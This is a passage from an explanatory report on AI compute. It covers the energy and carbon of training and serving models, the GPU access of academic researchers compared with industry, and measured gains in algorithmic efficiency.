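Final training runs use only part of the electricity that goes to training. If training still took two fifths of AI electricity across the industry, as it did at Google, and final runs took 10% to 23% of research electricity, as they did of research spending, then final runs would use 4% to 9% of AI electricity. An algorithm that halved the computation of final runs alone would save 2% to 5% of AI electricity. This estimate is rough because a dollar of research spending doesn't always buy the same amount of electricity, but the split would have to be very different for final runs to be the main consumer.

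The split between training and answering users also varies by developer. Mistral AI reports that a typical 400-token answer from its chatbot emits 1.14 grams of CO2e and uses up scarce materials equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony. The model's whole footprint includes 660 kg of such materials, measured the same way. That is enough for at most about 4.1 billion typical answers, which would emit some 4,700 tonnes of CO2e. If most answers resembled this typical one, they caused at most 23% of the model's emissions. Most of the rest presumably came from training and the hardware it needed.

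The emissions from using a popular model quickly match those from training it. Morrison and colleagues simulated users' requests to their models on a single H100 GPU and calculated how many it would take to match the emissions of training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model would need about 1 billion requests if they arrived one per second, and 21 billion if they all arrived at once, because the chip handles large groups of requests far more efficiently. The replies averaged roughly 200 tokens, so a service that produced 100 billion tokens a day would match the training emissions in between two days and six weeks.

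When a model serves many users, saving energy in training can be the wrong goal. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* gives the example of a company that spends 10% of its energy on training and 90% on serving users. Doubling the training energy to get a model that needs 20% less energy to run would cut the total by 8%. By the same arithmetic, a method that halved the training energy but produced a model that needs 10% more energy to run would raise the total by 4%.

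### Why a cut in FLOP may save less carbon

How much carbon a more efficient algorithm saves depends first on where the model is trained. The Allen Institute trained one OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and a matching model elsewhere. The LUMI run used 149 MWh and the other used 114 MWh, but Morrison and colleagues count zero emissions for the LUMI run and 70 tonnes for the other. By their count, a more efficient algorithm would have saved electricity in both runs but reduced emissions only in the one outside LUMI.

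Published emissions also depend on how a company accounts for the clean power it buys. In 2020 the grid that supplied Google's Iowa data centre emitted 0.478 kg per kWh. Google's net figure was 0.080 kg, after it subtracted clean power it had bought on the same grid for the same hours. Looser rules allow a company to offset electricity used in Georgia in July with clean electricity from Montana in November. A developer that reports zero emissions on this basis can't report any carbon saving from a better algorithm, even if the algorithm lets a nearby power station burn less coal.

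Patterson's group also answers the objection that moving training to a clean data centre pushes other work into dirtier ones. The group argues that data centres have spare capacity and that a company signing long-term contracts for wind power pays for new turbines. This argument holds when clean supply can grow as fast as demand. In the United States, slow grid connections are now leading developers to build gas-fired generators on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Efficient algorithms matter most at such sites, because saving a kilowatt-hour of electricity that emits 0.49 kg of CO2e avoids about ten times as much as saving one that emits 0.05 kg.

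Emissions also depend on the time of day at which a model is trained. Google delays some non-urgent work, including training, until carbon-free power is plentiful. A run that takes only a few hours can fit into a windy night, so making a run that short may cut its emissions by a larger percentage than its FLOP. Shortening a month-long run by a week doesn't have this added benefit, because the run still needs power at every hour of the day.

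Chips also use electricity when they aren't computing. In the OLMo runs, a GPU drew over 600 watts during training and just over 100 watts while the program paused to save a copy of the model. If an algorithm halves the FLOP but makes the chips wait more often, electricity use falls by less than half. Routing tokens between experts also uses electricity. The OLMo mixture-of-experts model, with 1 billion active parameters, used 10.8 MWh per trillion tokens, compared with 10 MWh for the dense model with 1 billion parameters, although the rule of six gives both the same number of FLOP.

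When thousands of chips pause and restart together during training, power stations have to adjust their output quickly, and those that can do so mostly burn fossil fuels. Morrison and colleagues warn that this can raise the carbon intensity of the whole supply. Batteries can absorb the swings in demand, and the IEA estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

Once a company has bought its chips, a more efficient algorithm barely changes the emissions from manufacturing them. A shorter run is assigned a smaller share of those emissions, but the total falls only if the company buys fewer chips. This matters more on cleaner grids, where manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions. On a grid that emits 0.05 kg of CO2e per kWh, an H100 with the overhead assumed earlier causes about 52 grams of CO2e per hour through its electricity, compared with 13 grams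 from manufacturing on Morrison's estimate. Replacing the chip after two years instead of four would double the manufacturing figure to 26 grams. Morand and colleagues argue for counting emissions over the hardware's whole life, because otherwise a more efficient chip can appear to save emissions that have only moved to the factory.

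## How much computing power researchers outside the leading companies have

A typical academic who works on AI can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) report this figure in *$100K or 100 Days*, based on their April 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world. They asked respondents, about 60% of whom were PhD students, what one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned.

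### Three counts of GPUs

Some of the best-equipped survey respondents could use four GPUs for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. They mostly used A100s and two cheaper cards, the desktop RTX 3090 and the workstation A6000. Only 10% had access to H100s.

Eighty-five percent of respondents had no budget for renting GPUs in the cloud. Owning is cheaper for a group that keeps its GPUs busy. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, while reserving the same hardware from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Over five years, that works out to 57 cents per GPU-hour for the purchased server and $1.86 for the reserved one, although the first figure leaves out electricity and maintenance staff. But a group that owns four GPUs can't have forty for the week before a deadline. Some respondents waited two or three days for a GPU on their university's cluster,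 and 41% couldn't spread a job over several servers, which limits the size of model they can train however many GPUs the university owns.

66% of respondents rated their access at 3 or less on a scale of 1 to 5, but a 3 meant they could run "many but not all" of the experiments they wanted. People with far better access complain too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at NVIDIA, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint is that they want more GPUs. Dissatisfaction is therefore a poor measure of the gap between universities and companies, and the number of chips is a better one.

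The survey had a small sample of fifty people, who chose to take part. Khandelwal and colleagues spread it by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels that several universities share, so it may have attracted people who were already frustrated about compute. The survey is also more than two and a half years old.

A larger and newer survey had similar results. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors from 118 institutions about 312 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists and social media. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and around half or more used one to four. Hao and colleagues also collected the GPU counts reported in papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to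 2024. The median was again four GPUs, but a few papers used so many that the mean was 46.

Only about 17% of papers gave a GPU count, and those counts tend to be too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the printed count with the author's own answer for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some of the extra GPUs had probably run experiments left out of the paper.

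Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) followed the trend over a longer period in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from 13,921 papers at three leading language-processing conferences, and checked its accuracy against 400 papers that people had read. For each of the 5,360 papers that gave both details, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest setup by the GPUs' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The median rose from about 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the peak speed of four A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine or more GPUs.

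The median setup became about 69% faster each year, while the compute used to train frontier language models grew fivefold a year. The comparison is rough because total compute also depends on how long the chips run, which most papers omit.

Both studies of papers leave out people who dropped an idea because they couldn't get enough GPUs. They also miss much of the computation behind papers that query a commercial model over the internet, which often list no hardware even though they depend on the company's chips.

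Most researchers in companies don't seem to have vast clusters either, at least for the work they publish. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU numbers between academic and industrial papers. Chen and colleagues did find one, with papers that had an industry author reporting 85% more peak speed than other papers from the same year, conference and topic. But that difference is tiny compared with the gap between either group and a frontier training run. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found few differences in compute use between academics and industry researchers. The main divide is probably between the few teams that train frontier models and everyone else, including many of those teams' colleagues.

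### What four GPUs can train

Suppose a researcher has four A100s for 30 days, which only the better-equipped of Khandelwal's respondents could get. At 40% utilisation, this gives

4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ s ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

A frontier-scale training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 77,000 times as much computation as a researcher can get from four chips in 30 days, and about 330,000 times as much as the same chips can provide in a week.

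With 20 tokens per parameter, the month's budget would be enough to train a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters on 66 billion tokens. Many published models were trained on far more text for their size. EleutherAI trained each of its Pythia models, which it built for research on how language models learn, on about 300 billion tokens. The table shows how long four A100s would take to train some well-known models, based mostly on the compute figures that Khandelwal and colleagues list.

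| Model | Training compute | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small model from the earlier example | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 days |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 days |
| ViT, an image classifier from Google | 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 11 days |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 19 days |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 44 days |
| RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 111 days |
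| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 10 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 616 years |
| Frontier-scale run | 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,300 years |

These times assume that each model fits in the chips' memory, but the last two do not. The times for the smaller models are realistic. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100s with default settings and estimated that the whole run would take 41 days.

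A month on four A100s is enough for research on training methods if the models are small. It covers ten runs of the 1-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, so a researcher could compare two optimisers at five step sizes each. It isn't enough to train RoBERTa, a model from 2019, even once. RoBERTa's developers used about 1,000 GPUs for a day.

The month's compute budget equals about 900 hours on H100s, which would cost only $2,700 at the rental price used earlier. A modest grant could therefore double what a typical academic has, and the 10,000 GPU-hours that a newcomer can apply for in the UK would multiply it by eleven. A university can afford to move from three-day runs to month-long ones, but not from there to the frontier, because even a hundred times the month's budget is less than a seven-hundredth of the compute for one frontier-scale run.

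Few academics train large models from scratch. In Khandelwal's survey, 17% of respondents ran pretraining experiments with models of less than a billion parameters, while 70% to 80% used GPUs to fine-tune models, run finished ones or train small ones. Hao and colleagues collected roughly 6,500 papers on foundation models. About 74% had academic senior authors, but only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining. Companies build about nine in ten notable models, according to counts that Allen and Taufer and Klosowski cite.

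### How fast university computers are growing

In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the shared computers of about 50 leading American universities with those of national laboratories and companies. They estimate that from 2020 to 2025, capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. Over five years, these rates multiply capacity by 2.3, 6 and 18.

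The order is believable, but the growth rates are unreliable. Shu and colleagues represent the national laboratories by the fastest machine of 2020, at 0.20 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second), and El Capitan in 2024, at 1.74 exaflops. Speed therefore grew 72% a year, not 43%. El Capitan also works mainly on simulations of nuclear weapons, so its speed does little to help AI researchers. The industrial examples include NVIDIA's Eos, which reaches 18.4 exaflops in an eight-bit format, whereas the standard ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic. Chips are many times faster with eight-bit numbers, so part of the apparent gap comes from the choice of format.

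Growth of 18% a year is also much slower than the 69% that Chen's figures imply for the hardware in published papers. This may be partly because those papers include work from companies, and because researchers could choose the newest GPUs, whose 16-bit speed has risen much faster than their 64-bit speed. A campus computer has to serve chemists and astronomers too, and many of their programs run on CPUs. In Shu's survey, the median university machine had six CPUs for every GPU. AI researchers have probably gained computing power faster than their universities as a whole.

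Even the best campus machines are far from frontier scale. The University of Florida's HiPerGator AI, one of the fastest, has 1,120 A100 GPUs. If all of them were used for nothing else, the frontier-scale run would take nearly 23 years.

Universities that can afford more chips may not have data centres that can power and cool them. Steven Goodman, a technology director at Marquette University in Wisconsin, writes in EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026) that a rack of current AI chips can draw 60 to 100 kilowatts. Traditional academic data centres were designed for 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack. The eight GPUs in a single H100 server can draw 5.6 kilowatts, more than the weakest of these racks can supply. Upgrading a data centre requires new power lines and often liquid cooling, which can take years to install.

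Rising prices make the problem worse. In early 2026, demand from AI companies pushed up memory prices so quickly that fixed academic equipment budgets lost an estimated 40% to 60% of their purchasing power for memory-rich systems between the proposal and the award, according to StoreHub (2026), a report on data storage research. Companies with long-term supply contracts are better protected against such jumps.

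### Rich and poor universities

Some academics have far more computing power than four A100s provide, and others have far less. One of Khandelwal's Swiss respondents was looking forward to a national machine with about 10,000 high-end GPUs for the country's universities. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. On paper, those four cards together are slightly slower than one A100, and each has less than a third of its memory.

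Some universities also subsidise their machines heavily. According to Shu and colleagues, a research group at the University of Florida can buy five years' use of a GPU for $1,200, or less than three cents an hour. The university pays for the electricity, cooling and staff.

Access varies within a university as well. About 70% of America's most research-intensive universities (the R1 category) run condo programmes, in which research groups buy part of a shared cluster and get priority on it. Other users can run jobs when those parts are idle. This makes good use of the hardware, but groups with large grants wait less than groups without them.

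Allen and Taufer describe a similar divide in research money. They use the 2025 Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university computing departments about their finances. In the latest year, research spending at the 90th percentile rose 60%, from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed.

That jump may overstate the trend. The figures cover only 57 departments, so five or six of them lie above the 90th percentile, and a few very large grants could account for much of the increase. The survey also leaves out departments that don't award doctorates, which are likely to have the least money. Median spending rose by about 50% over the five years from 2020, before adjusting for inflation, but the latest year's gains went mainly to the departments that spend the most.

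The gap is also geographical. EPSCoR is an NSF programme for states that have historically received little federal research funding. Allen and Taufer compared computing research at 146 R1 universities, the top research category, and found median spending of $6.1 million in EPSCoR states and $14.9 million elsewhere. The comparison leaves out the poorer colleges in both groups of states.

Research spending is an indirect measure of computing power, because it also pays for salaries and students. Some of the difference may reflect smaller departments, in which case the gap per researcher would be narrower. But departments usually need grants to buy GPUs, and grants are getting harder to win. NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 fiscal year, even though its total funding held steady, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

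### The distribution between countries

The differences between countries are larger still. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford looked for AI chips in 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) run by nine cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these regions, in only 33 countries, had AI chips. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running trained models, which leaves 24 where a customer could rent hardware for training.

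The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China had 22 and the European Union had 27, which together made up 57% of the total. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa was the only African one.

The count of cloud regions is a poor measure of how much computing power each country has, because a region with a hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out smaller local providers, public supercomputers and the chips that companies keep for their own use. According to the OECD, a 2023 pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, but it covered six providers instead of nine, so comparing the two counts doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

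*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, estimates that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A government may therefore depend on a company subject to American law even for data centres in its own country.

Location matters less for individual researchers than these maps suggest. Someone in Kenya can train a model on rented chips in Germany if the data may leave the country and someone pays the bill. Paying is the harder condition for most academics, judging by the 85% of Khandelwal's respondents who had no cloud budget. For them, chips owned by their university or government matter more than a nearby commercial data centre.

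Hardware in published papers also varies by country, though not simply with national wealth. Chen and colleagues ranked each year's papers by reported GPU capacity and found that China had the largest share of its papers in the top fifth, at 30.4%. Canada, the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were also above 20%, while Israel, Spain and Switzerland were below it. These figures cover only papers at three conferences that gave details of their GPUs. A paper with authors in two countries counts for both, so some of the hardware may belong to a partner abroad.

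## Whether having less compute holds research back

Researchers who lack compute might publish fewer papers, avoid questions that take a lot of computation to answer, or be unable to check what the leading companies say about frontier models. Studies of the compute divide seem to contradict one another partly because they measure different harms.

### Who publishes at AI conferences

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) provides evidence that some universities have lost ground. It counts the papers that companies and universities published at 57 leading computer science conferences from 2000 to 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing.

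The study's turning point is 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The result surprised most experts and quickly made deep learning popular. Deep learning changed AI conferences but barely affected other conferences, which can therefore help show how AI conferences would have developed without it.

A simple before-and-after comparison of the two groups requires that they followed parallel trends before 2012. Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm this, so they used the generalised synthetic control method instead. It estimates the common trends in the 47 other conferences, then uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how strongly that conference responds to each trend. These estimates are combined to predict the number of papers at each AI conference from 2012 onwards. The estimated effect is the actual number minus the predicted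 number.

| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Effect at AI conferences, papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | +4.2 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −5.6 |

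The prediction accounts for how many papers each conference accepted, so a negative effect means that a group had a smaller share of papers than expected. It doesn't mean that these universities published less than before, because AI conferences grew enormously in those years.

A paper counts once for every group with an author on it, so the gains of companies and elite universities overlap. Companies published about 8 more papers a year per conference on their own and 41 more with universities, mostly those in the top 50. When Ahmed and Wahed split the credit for each paper among its authors, the gain for elite universities fell to 18 papers, and universities ranked 51–200 also lost ground. The loss for universities ranked 201–300 stayed between 12 and 15 papers under every ranking and counting method they tried.

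They also checked whether the method finds effects where none should exist. They found no jump in company papers at software engineering conferences, and none at AI conferences when they moved the turning point to 2009. These checks make the companies' gain more credible but don't test the universities' loss.

The evidence that compute caused the change is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed used OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind each year's best-known models. As compute rose, companies and elite universities published more at AI conferences, while universities ranked below 100 published less than expected. But they had only one compute figure for each year, and 2019 alone makes up about 85% of the total for all twenty years. Anything else that grew quickly in AI in the late 2010s would fit the pattern about as well. Ahmed and Wahed mention two other possible causes: companies had large private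 datasets and hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

They also compared the words in abstracts from AAAI, a large AI conference. Researchers at lower-ranked universities mentioned GPUs and deep learning less often than those at large companies did, and wrote more about older methods such as support vector machines, which need far less computation. A shortage of GPUs could explain this difference, but so could a shortage of people who know how to train deep networks.

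Deep learning therefore probably reduced lower-ranked universities' share of AI research, and having less compute is plausibly part of the reason. But academics as a whole still lead about three quarters of papers on foundation models.

### What researchers say holds them up

Surveys can cover work that never reached a conference. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 language-processing researchers. In the previous year, 57.4% had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects because they lacked compute, while 36.2% had not had this problem. The survey didn't record how many experiments they had missed or whether they published the paper anyway.

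Students had the fewest GPUs and struggled more than researchers at large companies to reproduce earlier results. People at small companies were also among those with the fewest GPUs, but they had the least trouble running their experiments. How short of compute people feel evidently depends on what they are trying to do as well as on how much they have.

The respondents may not be typical. Lee and colleagues recruited them by email and on Twitter for a survey about compute and its environmental impact, which would appeal most to people who already worried about these issues. Three team members had earlier written "Green AI" or the paper with the five-car estimate.

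A survey from the following summer gives a different impression. *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser, Gelles et al., 2023) and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) both analyse it. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the two publications use the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence. CSET looked for people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked in AI jobs. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from less than 2% of the people on its contact list.

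The researchers were more concerned about talent than about compute. When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and only a fifth would buy compute first.

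They also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for lack of it. A lack of compute seems to change projects more often than it stops them.

Academics and industry researchers reported about the same number of GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, although an academic's GPU may well be slower. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they weren't significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their future work.

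Gelles and colleagues name four groups whose needs or preferences differed from the general pattern: heavy users of compute, people who work on language models, employees of AI start-ups, and academics who rely entirely on cloud computing. Heavy users worried more about access and changed their plans more often because they lacked compute. Heavy users in academia were the most worried. These groups were too small for firm conclusions, but they include the people who would want to train large models.

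Foundation models have also become a larger part of the field since the survey, which took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues found that they were the subject of 2% of papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. In an opinion piece for *The Hill*, Musser had warned against basing policy on "a few important but anomalous language models". Language models are no longer an anomaly in AI research, so the 2022 averages are a poor guide to what researchers need now. However, most of the newer papers use or adapt existing models, which takes much less compute than training them.

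Many researchers already wanted public computing in 2022. Asked what government help would be useful, 325 chose grants and 268 chose compute. CSET warns that large public computers could widen the gaps among researchers, because heavy users of compute have the most reason to apply for more.

### Hardware, acceptance and citations

If compute limited the quality of research, papers that used more hardware should do better. Hao and colleagues tested this on accepted foundation-model papers, which typically used four GPUs. The number of GPUs was only modestly linked to citations. Total speed in FLOP per second, which also reflects how new the GPUs are, had a stronger link. But institutions that can afford the newest GPUs tend to have other advantages, such as well-known researchers, so the chips themselves may not explain the stronger link.

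They also compared accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones from ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejections. On average, the rejected papers used fewer GPUs and had smaller teams. But the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar, so hardware can't have decided the outcome of many submissions.

For each year from 2020 to 2023, Chen and colleagues ranked language-processing papers by the peak speed of their reported hardware. The top fifth had 84% to 90% of the total computing capability but received only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards.

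Hardware matters more than this contrast suggests. Some papers use hundreds of times as much hardware as others, but nobody would expect them to receive hundreds of times as many citations. If hardware and citations were unrelated, the fifth of papers that used the most hardware would receive about 20% of citations. They received roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times that share. A paper in this group also had a 14.5% chance of being among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% for other papers.

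Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for the conference, the size of the team and the number of organisations involved. Papers that used ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 5.8. A paper at the 50th percentile with four A100s would be between the 53rd and 54th with 40. Hardware explained only another 0.4% of the variation. On a different percentile scale, which covers papers beyond language processing, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

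The link looks larger in raw citation counts, where ten times as much hardware was associated with 61% more citations. Both results can be true if hardware mainly helps papers that are already successful, because a paper near the top can gain hundreds of citations without moving up many percentile points.

The authors' reputations don't seem to explain much of the effect. Among the papers with full data, accounting for the authors' and institutions' earlier records and patterns of collaboration reduced the rise from 3.1 points to 2.7. The rise could still reflect something Chen and colleagues couldn't measure, such as how ambitious a project was from the start.

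### Why these findings can all be true

The value of hardware can be hard to see in accepted papers. Suppose two groups of researchers, one with many GPUs and one with few, each submit 300 papers. In each group, 100 papers have ideas worth 1 point, 100 worth 2, and 100 worth 3. Larger experiments add a point to every paper from the group with many GPUs, and reviewers accept any paper with at least 3 points.

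The well-equipped group publishes 200 papers, averaging 3.5 points, and the other group publishes 100, averaging 3. More hardware added a full point to every paper and doubled the number accepted. But the accepted papers alone would show a difference of only half a point, because the group with few GPUs needed better ideas to be accepted. The comparison of accepted and rejected ICLR papers suggests that the real effect on acceptance is much smaller than in this example, but it can't include papers that people never wrote.

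Researchers also choose questions they can study with the compute they have. One of CSET's respondents wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this will rarely have to reject a project for lack of compute, and may publish just as many papers. Chen and colleagues can't detect the effect of such choices either, because they compare each paper with others on the same topic. If people with few GPUs move to topics that need little hardware, the comparison doesn't count any advantage of the topics they left.

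Incomplete reporting adds to the uncertainty. The citation estimates of Chen and colleagues rest on only 2,194 papers, partly because most authors don't report the type or number of their GPUs. If authors with much less or much more hardware than usual are less likely to report it, the estimates could be too high or too low.

Surveys also miss people. CSET found most of its academic contacts through papers at 20 leading AI venues, so researchers who had stopped submitting to them were unlikely to be contacted. Ahmed and Wahed found that lower-ranked universities had become less well represented at such conferences. About a third of the university email domains in CSET's sample belonged to universities ranked below 200, so it reached a wide range of institutions, but mostly the researchers there who had managed to publish.

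The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lower-ranked universities can lose part of their share of AI papers even if most researchers who remain in the field care more about finding good colleagues than about buying GPUs, and even if hardware makes only a modest difference to how often their papers are cited.

### A narrower choice of questions

The best-supported claim is that a lack of compute limits which questions researchers take up. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied about 650 models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. It counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic teams built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone built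 81%.

The gap between companies and universities was just as clear among language models and other models that learn from unlabelled data. Of the 23 such models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

Universities without large computers don't build large models. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for a wider effect in about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. From 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams, and a 2.8% fall in language modelling.

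The list of words includes "GPU" and "parallelism" but also vaguer terms such as "size" and "months", although the result held when the team changed the list. The direction of causation is less certain. Rising computing needs may push academics out of a subfield, but companies that enter it for commercial reasons may also bring their large experiments.

Hao and colleagues found that 13% of foundation-model papers were about pretraining, and that these used significantly more GPUs than papers about adapting or running models. Three quarters of CSET's respondents had revised projects to fit their compute. Researchers also turn to models that companies release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

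This narrowing directly affects research on efficient training. Besiroglu and colleagues found that prominent industry papers on language processing often dealt with splitting training across chips, saving memory and keeping training stable, while leading academic papers mostly didn't. Researchers meet these problems when they train large models, so people who never train one have less reason to work on them and fewer chances to test a solution.

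A division of labour between academia and industry isn't necessarily bad for science. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic research is often more diverse than industrial research and doesn't always need much compute. Ahmed and Wahed cite evidence that ties between academia and industry can make researchers more productive, because each side specialises. The CSET respondent who avoided compute-heavy projects saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" in the remaining areas.

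Specialisation becomes a problem when answering a good question takes a lot of compute but offers little profit. Besiroglu and colleagues give two examples: models for neglected tropical diseases and models for languages with little available text. Companies have little reason to pay for this work, and universities may not be able to afford it.

Funding, as well as compute, influences what researchers choose to study. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may choose work that funders will pay for over work they think matters most, though they say nobody yet knows how common this is. More GPUs wouldn't remove that incentive, and might strengthen it if researchers had to compete for them by proposing fashionable projects.

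Conferences could make small-scale work more attractive. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a 2026 ICML position paper, proposes separate benchmark tracks for methods that use little compute. A researcher with four GPUs could then compete with others who have similar hardware, but would still need more to find out whether a method works at large scale.

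### Outside checks on frontier models

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that if companies build nearly all the large models, fewer independent people will look for faults in them. Companies have reasons to test their own models, since a model that fails is worth less. But customers often can't judge the risks, some harms fall on people who aren't customers, and a company that spends longer on testing may lose its lead to a competitor. Academics have less to lose from publishing bad news. One Google employee reportedly lost their job over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which they wrote with colleagues and researchers outside the company.

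None of these studies measured how many faults outsiders find in frontier models, or how many more they would find with better hardware. The closest measure is how often teams publish their code. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and found that 73% of the teams had done so. Their statistical model puts the rate at about 81% for purely academic teams and 49% for purely industrial ones. The gap is statistically significant, but the sample is small, and published code may go unchecked.

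In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) makes a similar argument based on scientific freedom. Researchers without industry-scale computing power can study small models and efficient methods, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. He adds no new measurements, so weaker scrutiny of those systems remains a plausible harm that nobody has shown to be widespread.

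Access to models matters as much as compute. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs permission to test it more than they need a large computer. Studying its internal workings requires its parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give outside researchers controlled access to their models, and that independent auditors check what the companies say about safety. Both measures could improve scrutiny even if universities got no more compute.

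Claims about training are much harder to check, because access to the finished model isn't enough. Suppose a company reports that a new algorithm halved the compute needed for a frontier-scale run. To test this directly, an outsider would have to train one model with the old method, using 10²⁶ FLOP, and another with the new method, using half as much. At the rental price assumed earlier, the two runs would cost about $310 million. Outsiders must therefore rely on smaller experiments, or on results that companies choose to publish, to learn how much new algorithms reduce compute.

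## How much better algorithms have saved, and at which budgets

Published estimates of how fast training algorithms improve range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The data are poor, and the estimates also measure different things. Some count better training text as an algorithmic improvement. Some cover frontier models, and others cover small networks that train in a few hours.

### The measured record

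In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks from public code until each reached that score, and counted the FLOP used. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

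That network, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes but 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass, so it cut total training arithmetic by a factor of only 4.3.

The 44-fold gain depends somewhat on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown reduced the step size smoothly instead of in sudden drops, the measured efficiency of the newer networks often rose two- to fourfold.

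Savings in dollars can be much larger than savings in FLOP. In DawnBench, a public contest, the price of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found that better algorithms had cut the FLOP needed to reach that accuracy about tenfold. Even if the contestants used all of that gain, faster chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilisation would still account for a factor of 18.

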